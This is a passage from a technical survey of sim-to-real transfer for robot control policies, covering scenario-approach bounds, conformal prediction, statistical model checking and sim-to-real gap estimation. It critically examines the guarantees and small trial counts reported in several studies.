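Finding $W_\xi$ requires data from the real system, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators instead. At every training step, it applies the same action from the same state in $n$ simulators and adds up the variances of the next state's components. It multiplies this sum by a weight $\lambda$ and adds the result to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. In recordings of a four-legged robot, disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

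By the main theorem, if the penalty is at least as large as the true error term, and some policy meets the budget with the penalty included, the resulting policy also meets the budget on the real system. The theorem doesn't establish that the penalty, $\lambda$ times the disagreement, is large enough. As and colleagues prove a bound on the real error that contains the disagreement, terms that shrink as $n$ grows, and a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real system may be from the mixture of all the simulators, and increasing $n$ doesn't reduce it. The distance that defines $\varepsilon$ is infinite if the real system can do something that has zero probability in every simulator.

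For example, suppose the simulated brakes slow a car at between 4 and 5 m/s², depending on the simulator, and always respond at once. If the car starts braking at 10 m/s, its simulated speed 0.1 s later is between 9.5 and 9.6 m/s. A real car whose brakes take 0.1 s to respond is still moving at 10 m/s. The simulated speeds differ by at most 0.1 m/s, but they are all at least 0.4 m/s too low. A large $\lambda$ could make up for this error, but an engineer who didn't know about the delay couldn't work out how large it should be.

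In practice, the researchers start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it in tests on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, which engineers have to judge from what they know about the simulator. Later tests deliberately bring the robot closer to the budget.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, with ten trials per policy. SPiDR met the cost budget on both. Ordinary domain randomization met it in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. On the Go1, policies trained with SPiDR completed every trial without falling. Policies from RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. This comparison is hard to interpret because RAMU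 used default settings and a single training simulator.

The trial counts are small. Ten trials of one policy without a fall show, with 95% confidence, only that it falls in at most 26% of such trials. For five trials, the limit is 45%. The budget limits only the average cost, so a robot can stay within it and still fall occasionally.

Simpler remedies did worse. In a simulated test, widening the range of the race car's throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make ordinary domain randomization safe. On the real car, training with a budget of zero also failed, because the optimizer never found a policy that met it.

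### An octorotor that turned to face its route

Randomization covers only what engineers think to vary. In *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024) trained a policy to keep an eight-rotor drone on course in wind. A conventional controller steered the drone, and every half second the policy could change the target velocity by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. Training varied the wind and the direction of flight and added noise to the measurements, but the simulated drone was always commanded to face the same way.

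The real drone's autopilot turned the aircraft to face each new waypoint and used its own software in place of the simulation's conventional controller. The researchers made five flights, then repeated them in simulation using wind estimated from the real drone's drift. They measured the drone's distance from the straight line between waypoints. The figures for the E-shaped route are averages over four real and two simulated flights.

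| Route | Flight | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| Longer, with complex turns | Simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |
| Longer, with complex turns | Real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |

To look for the cause, the researchers compared the distribution of each measurement in real and simulated flight, and the drone's heading differed most. They also trained two neural networks on simulated flights, one to reconstruct measurements and one to predict the next state. Both networks made their largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one. The heading is therefore a likely cause, but the autopilot software had also changed, and no flight tested the two changes separately.

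In simulation, the drone almost always stayed within a corridor extending 2 m on each side. In physical flights, it was outside that corridor for about a sixth to a fifth of the time. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the transfer may be good enough because no flight left a 5 m corridor, though on the longer route the drone came within 2 cm of that limit. Whether the result counts as safe depends on which corridor the engineer required before the flight.

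### Task success and safety

The drone completed all five flights, so counting only completed flights would have given five successes out of five. The Go1 results also show a difference between task performance and safety. Ordinary domain randomization and SPiDR lost a similar amount of task performance on the real robot, but only SPiDR kept the joints within the safety budget. The cost counted every step at which a joint was in the outer quarter of its range, where the robot's legs can hit each other.

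Kim and colleagues don't count task success in itself as evidence of safety, and they count robustness only if a study connects it to a specific hazard, for instance by showing that the robot avoids an unsafe state more often. The hazards they consider include harm to people, damage to objects, and states from which the robot can't recover. By this standard, a trial in which a robot arm puts a glass on a shelf is evidence about safety only if someone also measured how hard the arm gripped the glass and how close it came to a person.

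Long tasks widen the difference, because an early error may not cause a visible problem until much later. A robot might pick up a part at a slightly wrong angle, carry it without trouble, and jam it into a fixture several steps later. Scoring each step separately would count the pick-up as a success.

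## Probabilistic guarantees from sampled scenarios

Domain randomization trains a policy on random simulators but gives no upper bound on how often the policy will fail in a new one. The *scenario approach* also uses random draws, but it provides such a bound. A *scenario* is one complete case, for example a particular load, road surface and brake delay. An engineer would like a design that works in every scenario, but there are usually infinitely many. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, draw $N$ scenarios at random, find the best design that works in all of them, and bound the probability that it fails in a new scenario.

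Suppose the only design decision is how far from a wall a car starts to brake. The shortest distance that works in all $N$ scenarios is the longest of the $N$ stopping distances. Let $q$ be the distance that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all stops exceed. The longest sampled stop is shorter than $q$ only if every sampled stop is, and this has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The violation probability is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence

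$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This formula gave the limit of 5% from 59 stops. A limit of 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 stops, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. A limit of one in a million at the same confidence requires about 3 million stops.

### The theorem for several decision variables

A design usually has several adjustable numbers, collected in a vector $x$ with $d$ components. Let $\mathcal X_\delta$ be the set of designs that work in scenario $\delta$. The *scenario program* is

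$$\min_x\ c^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad x \in \mathcal X_{\delta_1},\ \dots,\ x \in \mathcal X_{\delta_N},$$

where $c^\top x$ is the cost of the design. If $x_N^*$ is the solution and $V(x_N^*)$ its violation probability, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove that

$$\mathbb P^N\{V(x_N^*) > \varepsilon\} \ \leq\ \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

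The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $N$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$. For $d = 1$ it is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as for the car.

The scenarios must be independent draws from one distribution, but the engineer doesn't need to know that distribution. Each set $\mathcal X_\delta$ must be closed and *convex*. Convexity means that if two designs work in a scenario, so does every design on the straight line between them. The theorem also assumes that, for any finite number of scenarios, the set of designs that work in all of them has a nonempty interior and contains exactly one best design. If several are equally good, the result still holds as long as the engineer always picks the one with the smallest norm.

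The number of variables matters because it limits how many scenarios can shape the design. A scenario is a *support constraint* if removing it changes the solution. The braking distance has one, the longest stop, and a convex problem with $d$ variables has at most $d$. The other $N-d$ scenarios act as a test that the design has passed. If the engineer had named the $d$ supporting scenarios in advance, a design with a violation probability above $\varepsilon$ would pass this test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$. But any group of $d$ scenarios could turn out to be the supporting one, so we multiply by the number of groups to get $\binom{N}{d}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-d}$. This earlier bound comes from *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006). For ten variables, a 1% limit on the violation probability and 99.999% confidence, it requires 8,675 scenarios,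 while the newer theorem requires 2,942. The newer bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact for problems that always have $d$ support constraints.

The table gives the number of scenarios for 95% confidence.

| Decision variables | Violation probability at most 1% | At most one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 2 | 473 | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 913 | 9.2 million |
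| 10 | 1,568 | 15.7 million |
| 100 | about 11,700 | 117 million |

Raising the confidence requires far fewer additional scenarios than lowering the violation probability. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* explains that the number of scenarios depends on the confidence only through a logarithm. With one variable and a 1% limit on the violation probability, going from 95% to 99.999% confidence raises the number of scenarios from 299 to 1,146.

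### Counting support constraints afterwards

A problem with 100 variables may have only a few support constraints, but the engineer finds this out only after solving it. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, describe later results that use the number actually found. The *complexity* $k$ is the size of the smallest group of scenarios from which the same solution follows. With confidence $1-\beta$, the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon(k) = 1-t(k)$, where $t(k)$ lies between 0 and 1 and solves

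$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=k}^{N-1}\binom{i}{k}t^{\,i-k} = \binom{N}{k}t^{\,N-k}.$$

With 100 variables, 1,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the original theorem gives a limit of about 12%. If the solution turns out to depend on only three scenarios, the later result gives about 1.1%. An engineer who knew in advance that it could depend on no more than three would get 0.63%, so learning this from the solution instead raises the limit by only about half a percentage point.

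The later results also allow an engineer to ignore a few extreme scenarios. The optimiser may violate a constraint if it incurs a penalty, and every scenario whose constraint it violates counts towards the complexity. This improves the design's performance on the original objective but usually weakens the guarantee.

Many control problems aren't convex. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or right, but the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the original proof uses convexity only to bound the number of support constraints. If an engineer can bound that number another way, and the problem has no degenerate cases such as duplicated constraints, the theorem still holds.

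Finding the number of relevant scenarios can be the harder task. According to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), it may require removing scenarios one at a time and solving the non-convex problem again each time. A group larger than the smallest possible one still gives a valid but looser bound. For a neural network trained on 1,000 scenarios, even finding a larger group could mean training the network another 1,000 times. The training procedure would also have to return the same network whenever the relevant scenarios are the same.

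### Conformal prediction

An engineer can avoid counting support constraints by finishing the design first and then collecting new data. *Conformal prediction* does this for quantities such as the error of a position forecast. Suppose $n$ new runs give the errors $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the engineer wants a limit that the next error exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. The rule is to sort the errors and take the one with rank

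$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

from the bottom. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is the 95th smallest error.

The rule works because, when the next error is ranked with the $n$ earlier ones, it is equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is therefore among the $k$ lowest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$, and ties can only raise this probability. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no finite limit, so a finite limit at $\alpha = 1\%$ requires at least 99 runs.

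This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ errors is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a series of stops with wearing brakes isn't, because the longest stop is more likely to come last. Errors at successive moments of one run usually aren't exchangeable either, so engineers often use only the largest error from each run. Adaptive versions of the method adjust the limit during operation.

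The probability $\alpha$ is an average over the old data and the next run. With 299 stops and $\alpha = 1\%$, conformal prediction takes the third-longest stop as the limit, whereas the scenario approach takes the longest. If an engineer repeated the whole procedure many times, the third-longest stop would have a violation probability above 1% in about 42% of the repetitions, compared with about 5% for the longest. An engineer who collects data once and uses the limit for years may therefore prefer the scenario guarantee.

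### Testing a finished policy

If each run either meets the specification or violates it, the engineer can use *statistical model checking*, which freezes the policy, runs it in new random scenarios and counts the violations. If the number of runs is fixed in advance and there are no violations, the confidence is again $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, even for a neural network with millions of weights. As the second row of the table shows, 473 runs with one violation support the same claim as 299 runs with none.

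*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines this test with training. Its algorithm trains a policy on a small set of scenarios and then checks it on new ones. If it finds violations, it adds those scenarios to the training set and trains again. If it finds none, it returns the policy with a certificate that, with 99% confidence, the policy violates the specification in at most 1% of scenarios.

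Repeated testing could weaken the certificate, since an unsafe policy might eventually pass by luck. But the researchers report that a policy has to pass well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. A policy that fails in more than 1% of scenarios would have less than a 0.005% chance of passing 1,000, so even after 200 attempts, the total chance of an unsafe policy passing would be under 1%.

They also tested published policies for simulated walking robots, checking only whether the robot reached an unsafe state such as a fall. Of the 25 policies, 19 failed. They claim that their own policy for a humanoid "guarantees that the Humanoid agent never falls regardless of its initial state". The certificate is weaker, because it allows a fall from up to 1% of the sampled starting states.

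### A policy with its own operating region

The starting states themselves can be part of what the algorithm optimises. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use a curriculum that enlarges the set of starting states in stages:

1. Approximate the plant by a linear model, design a linear controller for it, and compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which this controller provably keeps the model within its limits.
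2. Train a neural policy on scenarios that start inside the ellipsoid.
3. Check the policy on new random scenarios, and return to training with any violations added.
4. Once the policy passes, stretch the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the training and checking.
5. If no policy passes for the larger ellipsoid, return to the last one that worked and stop stretching that axis. Finish when no axis can be stretched further.

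The final certificate has the form

$$\Pr\big(\text{score} < (1-\tau)\,r^\star \ \text{ or a safety limit is broken}\big) \leq 0.01$$

with 99% confidence. Here $r^\star$ is the lowest score in the training scenarios and $\tau$ a small tolerance. The probability covers starting states drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, random disturbances, and runs of a fixed length.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the region from the first step for a cart that balances a pole, and 224.04 times the volume for a drone with four rotors. The cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so both figures correspond to axes about 57% longer on average ($1.57^4 \approx 6.1$ and $1.57^{12} \approx 224$).

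The regions also come with different guarantees. The first step proves that every start in its region is safe, but only for the linear model. The statistical certificate uses a more realistic simulator, but allows 1% of starts to fail. The drone's original region makes up only about 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail from every starting state in the original region and still pass. Checking the small region separately rules this out, and Curcio and colleagues report that their method passed in both regions.

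They then tested the linear controller and two neural policies on hardware. One of the policies had been trained with random noise in its observations and actions. The cart started 10, 20 or 28 cm from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. Each of the 18 combinations of controller, start and wind ran for 20 seconds. The policy trained with noise settled within 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the other two took between 2.4 seconds and the entire run.

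The drone flew between waypoints in an indoor cage, again with and without the fan. The policy trained with noise had the smallest average tracking error in both conditions, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on. Curcio and colleagues don't state how often they repeated each cart setting or how many times they flew the real drone. Even if the policy's six cart settings had been drawn at random, six runs without a failure would show only that the policy fails in at most 39% of cases, with 95% confidence.

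After the first stage of the curriculum, the cart policy trained without noise passed statistical verification in simulation but failed to stabilise the real cart, which shows how little the certificate establishes about hardware. The final policy succeeded, and Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for deployment. This is plausible, but the final policy had also trained for longer. The first-stage policy trained with noise completed the cart task with the same small starting region, so region size can't be the whole explanation.

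### When the real distribution differs

All of these guarantees apply to the distribution from which the scenarios were drawn, which for simulated runs is the simulator's. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without some known connection between the training and deployment distributions.

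One way to connect simulation to deployment is to bound the total-variation distance between their distributions by $\eta$. The probability of any event then differs by at most $\eta$ between the two, so a violation probability of at most $\varepsilon$ in simulation is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$ in deployment. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\eta = 2\%$, the bound is 3%, and no number of simulated runs can bring it below 2%.

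A robust version of conformal prediction makes the same correction by choosing a higher-ranked error. To keep a 5% limit with $\eta = 2\%$, the engineer aims for 3% in simulation and takes the 97th smallest of 99 errors instead of the 95th. If $\eta$ were 5% or more, no finite error bound would be valid.

Total variation can also be far too strict. If all simulated cars brake at exactly 4.50 m/s² and all real cars at exactly 4.49 m/s², the two distributions have no outcomes in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out this weakness and instead uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance outcomes must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For these cars, it is 0.01 m/s².

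Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use this distance to correct reachable sets computed from sampled runs. They enlarge the sets so that they hold up even if each run shifts by up to $R$. If the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most $\mu$, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the probability that a new run leaves the sets is at most

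$$\varepsilon(k) + \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

To see why, suppose the longest of the braking car's 299 simulated stops is 13.5 m, and the distribution of real stopping distances is within a Wasserstein distance of 1 cm of the simulated one. The engineer adds a margin of $R = 50$ cm, so the car starts braking 14 m from the wall. Real stops can be paired with simulated ones so that the average difference within a pair is at most 1 cm. A real stop longer than 14 m then requires either a simulated partner longer than 13.5 m or a difference of more than 50 cm. The probability of such a simulated stop is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. The probability of such a difference is at most 1/50, or 2%, because otherwise the average difference would exceed 1 cm. The corrected limit is therefore 3%, and a margin of 2 m would reduce it to 1.5%.

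Pantazis and Chong tested the bound in simulation, and fewer of the 3,000 shifted runs left the sets than it allowed. They had chosen both distributions, so they could calculate a valid $\mu$. For a physical system, an engineer has to justify $\mu$ with measurements from that system. If the distance in the braking example were 10 cm instead of 1 cm, a margin of 50 cm would give a limit of 21%.

### Rare events and adversaries

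Random sampling can easily miss a rare condition. Suppose a policy always crashes on ice, and each sampled scenario has a 0.1% chance of including ice. The policy has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests, and the certificate would be correct, since the true violation probability is 0.1%. But in a winter when 10% of trips involve ice, the policy crashes on 10% of trips.

The chance of a violation also grows with the number of runs. If runs are independent and each has a 1% chance of a violation, 100 runs have a 63% chance of at least one. A system that runs thousands of times therefore needs a far lower limit per run, and the number of tests required grows in inverse proportion to that limit. Three million physical runs of 10 seconds each would take almost a year of continuous testing. Simulated runs are faster, but the corrections for the sim-to-real gap are then much larger than the target.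 With a total-variation distance of only 0.01%, a simulated limit of one in a million becomes about one in 10,000.

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of simulated runs needed by drawing dangerous scenarios more often and giving each one less weight in the result. But the weights come from the assumed distribution, so if the assumed frequency of ice is wrong, the estimated crash rate will be wrong too.

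An adversary can choose a scenario instead of drawing one at random. If a policy fails from one starting state in a million, an attacker who can find and produce that state can make the policy fail every time. The enlarged sets of Pantazis and Chong allow for an adversary who shifts a run by up to $R$, but the run itself is still drawn at random. Protection against someone who chooses the whole scenario requires a worst-case guarantee.

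## Measuring the sim-to-real gap with few physical trials

To correct a simulated guarantee for the real world, an engineer needs a number, such as a limit on the model's error, that only measurements on the physical system can justify. These measurements take time and may damage the machine, so several methods are designed to extract as much information as possible from a few physical trials.

Akella and colleagues measure the error over single steps. Their model, called a *unicycle*, has only a position and a heading, and it obeys two commands, a forward speed and a turning rate. They used it to describe the small robots of the Robotarium, a testbed at Georgia Tech, and also a four-legged robot. On the four-legged robot, existing walking software turned the two commands into leg movements 1,000 times a second, and one step of the model covered 100 of these cycles. The procedure has six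 steps:

1. Choose a random position, drive the robot to within 10 cm of it, and record the state it is actually in.
2. Send the robot a random command. One model step later, compare its state with the model's prediction and record the size of the difference.
3. Hold the command for one to two seconds in total, so that the next measurement starts from a largely unrelated place.
4. After $N$ measurements, take the largest difference as the gap $\Lambda$.
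5. Add a random disturbance of size at most $\Lambda$ to every step of the model.
6. Test controllers on this disturbed model in several hundred random obstacle courses, and keep one that always succeeds.

On the Robotarium, 600 measurements gave a sim-to-real gap of 0.198. By the scenario theorem, this gap covers at least 99.5% of new one-step errors, with 95% confidence. It also exceeded the 99.5th percentile of all 2,400 measurements collected. The researchers then put the controllers on the robots without further tuning.

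| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| One-step errors used to find the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of new one-step errors within the gap, with 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
| Further hardware runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |
| Success rate that these runs support on their own, with 95% confidence | at least 93% | at least 74% |

### From one step to a whole run

In the simulated tests, the controller had to avoid crashes for 200 steps. If each step has a 0.5% chance of an error above the gap, these chances add up to a limit of 100% for the whole run, which guarantees nothing. Even if the steps were independent, 63% of runs would contain at least one such error. To lower the sum to 5%, the engineer would need a limit of 0.025% per step and therefore about 12,000 measurements.

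An error larger than the gap may not cause a crash, since feedback may correct it before it compounds. But the 0.5% applies to states and commands that the researchers drew at random, whereas a controller chooses its own commands and steers the robot to particular places. If the model is inaccurate only during sharp turns near the edge of the arena, such turns may make up less than 0.5% of the random measurements but most of a real run.

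An engineer could instead take the largest error in 59 complete runs, which gives the same 5% limit as the 59 measured stops. But this limit applies only to the controller that produced the runs, and if none of those runs crashed, they would support the same 5% limit on crashes without any model. An engineer can reuse one-step errors for many controllers, but this reuse also causes the distribution problem.

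Another weakness of the simulated tests is that they draw each disturbance independently and uniformly from the allowed set, so disturbances in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Real errors may all point the same way, for example if one wheel is slightly smaller than the other. Suppose a controller removes a tenth of the robot's sideways deviation at each step, and each step adds an error of at most 1 cm. Uniform random errors then lead to a typical deviation of 1.3 cm, while a constant error of 1 cm leads to a deviation of 10 cm. If there were an obstacle 8 cm away on that side, the physical robot would hit it even though hundreds of simulated runs would almost certainly show no collision.

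Akella and colleagues prove only that the robot's next state is probably among those the disturbed model *could* reach, not that the model reaches such states as often as the robot does. A worst-case proof over all disturbances up to $\Lambda$ would also cover the constant error, but it would require a more cautious controller.

The researchers also tried at least ten sets of controllers before settling on the final ones. A controller that fails in more than 1% of simulated scenarios has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, so with ten such controllers, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%. The concern is minor here because 20,000 further simulated scenarios confirmed the result for the final controllers.

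The hardware runs are the best evidence for the method because they tested the model, the gap and the controller together. However, they support only a much lower success rate than the simulated 99%. Supporting 99% would have taken 299 successful runs in a row on the Robotarium.

### Gaps that depend on state and input

A single number describes a model's errors only crudely. The value 0.198 combines metres and radians. A Robotarium robot can move at most 6.6 mm and turn at most 0.10 rad in one step, so most of the measured gap must come from the heading or from faulty measurements. Yet the disturbance set also allows a position error of 19.8 cm.

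Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, replace this number with a *simulation-gap function* $\gamma_i(x,u)$ for each component $i$ of the state. If $f$ is a simple mathematical model and $\hat f$ a more detailed simulator, the function has to satisfy

$$|\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \leq \gamma_i(x,u)$$

for every state $x$ and input $u$. The method covers the state space with small balls of radius $\epsilon$ and runs both systems for one step from the centre of each ball, with every possible input. An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the recorded differences. To cover the states between the centres, the method adds a margin $\mathcal L\epsilon$, where $\mathcal L$ limits how steeply the difference and the fitted function can change. The engineer can then design a controller for the simple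 model with a disturbance of up to $\gamma_i(x,u)$, which is small where the model is accurate and larger elsewhere.

Sangeerth and colleagues claim "100% correctness guarantees" for the bound. But they estimate the steepness of the difference from the same kind of data, and such estimates can be too low. A finer grid reduces the margin but requires more computation. For a simulated pendulum, reducing $\epsilon$ from $0.011$ to $0.0022$ lowered the largest bound for the angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.056.

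For a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the controller designed without the gap function hit an obstacle in the simulator, and the one designed with it reached the target. Taken at face value, though, the published bounds can't support a worst-case guarantee that the robot will arrive. The robot moves at most 1 cm in each 0.01 s step, while the bound allows a position error of about 6 cm. An error of that size in the wrong direction at every step would keep the robot from reaching its target, whatever the controller did. The successful run shows only that the actual errors were less harmful than the bound allows.

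The choice of polynomial can also make the bound too loose. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) uses a neural network instead and limits its steepness during training. Collecting the data and training the networks for one wheeled robot took about a day and a half.

The 2024 method assumed a simulator without randomness, which led to the 44 collisions in 1,000 runs mentioned earlier. In 2026, Sangeerth and colleagues ran the noisy simulator 1,000 times for each sampled state and input and bounded the *average* difference from the model. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, but its 95.95% guarantee covers only the expected trajectory. If a robot in a corridor swerves into the left wall in half its runs and the right wall in the other half, its average path still runs safely down the middle.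 The proof also bounds the chance of an error for only one state and input at a time, so the chance that the bound holds throughout a run may be lower than 95.95%.

All three works use a physics simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet, as the "real" system. The gap functions therefore bound the difference between a simple model and a detailed one, and the guarantee holds for the physical robot only if the simulator is accurate. The 2025 and 2026 works both leave measurements on physical systems to future work. As with neural simulation relations, those measurements would require bringing the robot into each state on the grid.

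### Testing a new policy on an old policy's data

A company that already runs a safe policy collects physical data every day. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use this data to decide whether a new policy, trained in simulation, is safe enough to replace the old one. Their method, Dejavu, makes this decision before the new policy acts on the real system.

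*Importance weighting* uses trials of a current policy to estimate how often a new one would fail. Suppose a car's current policy randomly brakes late in 20% of stops, and the new one would do so in 30%. In 1,000 recorded stops, the car came too close to the wall 10 times, always after braking late. Late braking would be 1.5 times as frequent under the new policy, so each of these events counts 1.5 times, and the estimated rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. This calculation doesn't use a simulator, so simulator errors can't affect the estimate.

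For a policy that acts repeatedly, the weights of successive actions multiply. If $\pi$ is the current policy, $\tilde\pi$ the new one and $c_t$ the cost at step $t$, the expected cost of the new policy is

$$J_C(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\geq 0} \gamma^t\, c_t \prod_{i=0}^{t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}\Big],$$

where $\gamma < 1$ discounts later costs and the average is over runs of the current policy. Ten late stops in a row would have a weight of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and a hundred would have a weight of about $4 \times 10^{17}$. A few runs could then dominate the whole estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights and trains the new policy to stay close to the old one. If the true weights exceed the cap, the estimate is too low, which is the unsafe direction. Engineers can look for this problem in the data, because without the cap the weights average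 exactly one.

The recorded runs are only a sample, so Dejavu computes an upper limit on the expected cost with a *betting confidence sequence*. Suppose each run has a cost $Y$ between 0 and 1, and an engineer wants to rule out an average cost of $m = 0.1$ or more. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the average is lower. After each run, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda\,(m - Y),$$

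where the gambler chooses $\lambda$ before seeing the result. With $\lambda = 1$, a run without cost multiplies the money by 1.1, and a run with the full cost of 1 multiplies it by 0.1. If the average cost really is 0.1, the game is fair, and the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the average is higher, the game is unfavourable and the chance is no greater. An engineer who sees the money reach 20 dollars can therefore rule out an average of 0.1 or more with 95% confidence. This takes 32 runs in a row without cost.

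A test with a fixed number of runs would need only 29, but the engineer couldn't check the result along the way and stop as soon as it looked good. The betting test lets the engineer check after every run, so it suits a system that keeps producing data.

With repeated updates, an unsafe policy is likely to pass eventually if each new one has a 5% chance of passing wrongly. Dejavu therefore fixes one error budget for the system's whole lifetime. The first baseline policy gets 1/2 of it, the second 1/6, the third 1/12 and so on, and these fractions add up to one. The candidates that might replace a baseline share its part. When a candidate passes, its share goes to the first test of the next one. This is valid because the theorem bounds the chance of a *first* unsafe deployment. Until that happens, every policy that passed was safe, so no passed test used up its share on a mistake.

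The guarantee requires a safe initial policy, costs with a known upper limit and a valid cap on the weights. The baseline policy data used to test a candidate can't also be used to train or select it. The runs must be independent, start from a fixed distribution and come from a system that doesn't change over time. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many deployed systems run without resets and do change. "Safe" again refers to the average cost, not to every run.

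A bad simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, but the candidates it produces are closer to the limit or beyond it, and candidates near the limit need more data. Let $s$ be the amount by which the candidate's expected cost is below the limit, and $\Gamma$ the amount by which the highest possible weighted cost is above it. At an error level of $\alpha$, a test that passes needs on average at least

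$$2\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1\alpha\Big)\,\frac{\Gamma}{s}$$

runs. For example, if discounted costs can add up to 100 and the weights can reach 10, the highest weighted cost is 1,000. With a limit of 10, an expected cost of 5 and the error level of Dejavu's first test in the experiments, 1.875%, this comes to about 1,570 runs. Doubling the cap on the weights would double it. Dejavu thus avoids dangerous trials, but it can require a lot of ordinary operation.

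Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmark tasks, with 20 training runs each and a total error budget of 10%. It met its guarantee on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, which penalises disagreement between simulators and needed its penalty tuned for each task. A method that learned directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often deployed policies above the cost limit. Twenty runs can check a 10% limit only roughly, because even 20 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14%.

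The target environments, which Tangri and Calliess call "production", were also simulations, and they trained the policies in deliberately optimistic versions of them. This setup is a fair test of the statistics, but it doesn't include hardware changes or any other difference the researchers didn't program. On two of the tasks, the methods that used production data could use up to 10 million steps of it. A physical robot taking 50 steps per second would need about 56 hours of operation to collect that much.

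### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Engineers can also use a simulator to make an estimate from real trials more precise, even if the simulator is biased. *Prediction-powered inference* runs many simulated trials and corrects their average with a smaller number of pairs, each consisting of a real trial and its simulated counterpart. If $f$ is the simulated result and $Y$ the real one, the estimate is

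$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 100 paired trials, it succeeds 88 times in simulation and 78 times in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points on these pairs, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 80%.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this method to robots that handle objects. It picks the settings for the real trials at random, which is necessary for valid confidence intervals. Because a simulator can't reproduce a physical setting exactly, it pairs each real trial with a simulated trial in an approximate copy of the setting.

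The number of real trials saved depends on how often the simulated and real results agree within a pair. If they disagree in 14 of the 100 pairs above, the 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points on either side of the estimate. With the real trials alone, it would extend about 8 points, so adding 10,000 simulations narrows the interval only as much as about 30 extra real trials would.

*Control variates* use the same idea but scale the correction to suit the data. With unlimited simulations, they reduce the variance of the estimate by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of real trials needed by 25%, and 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

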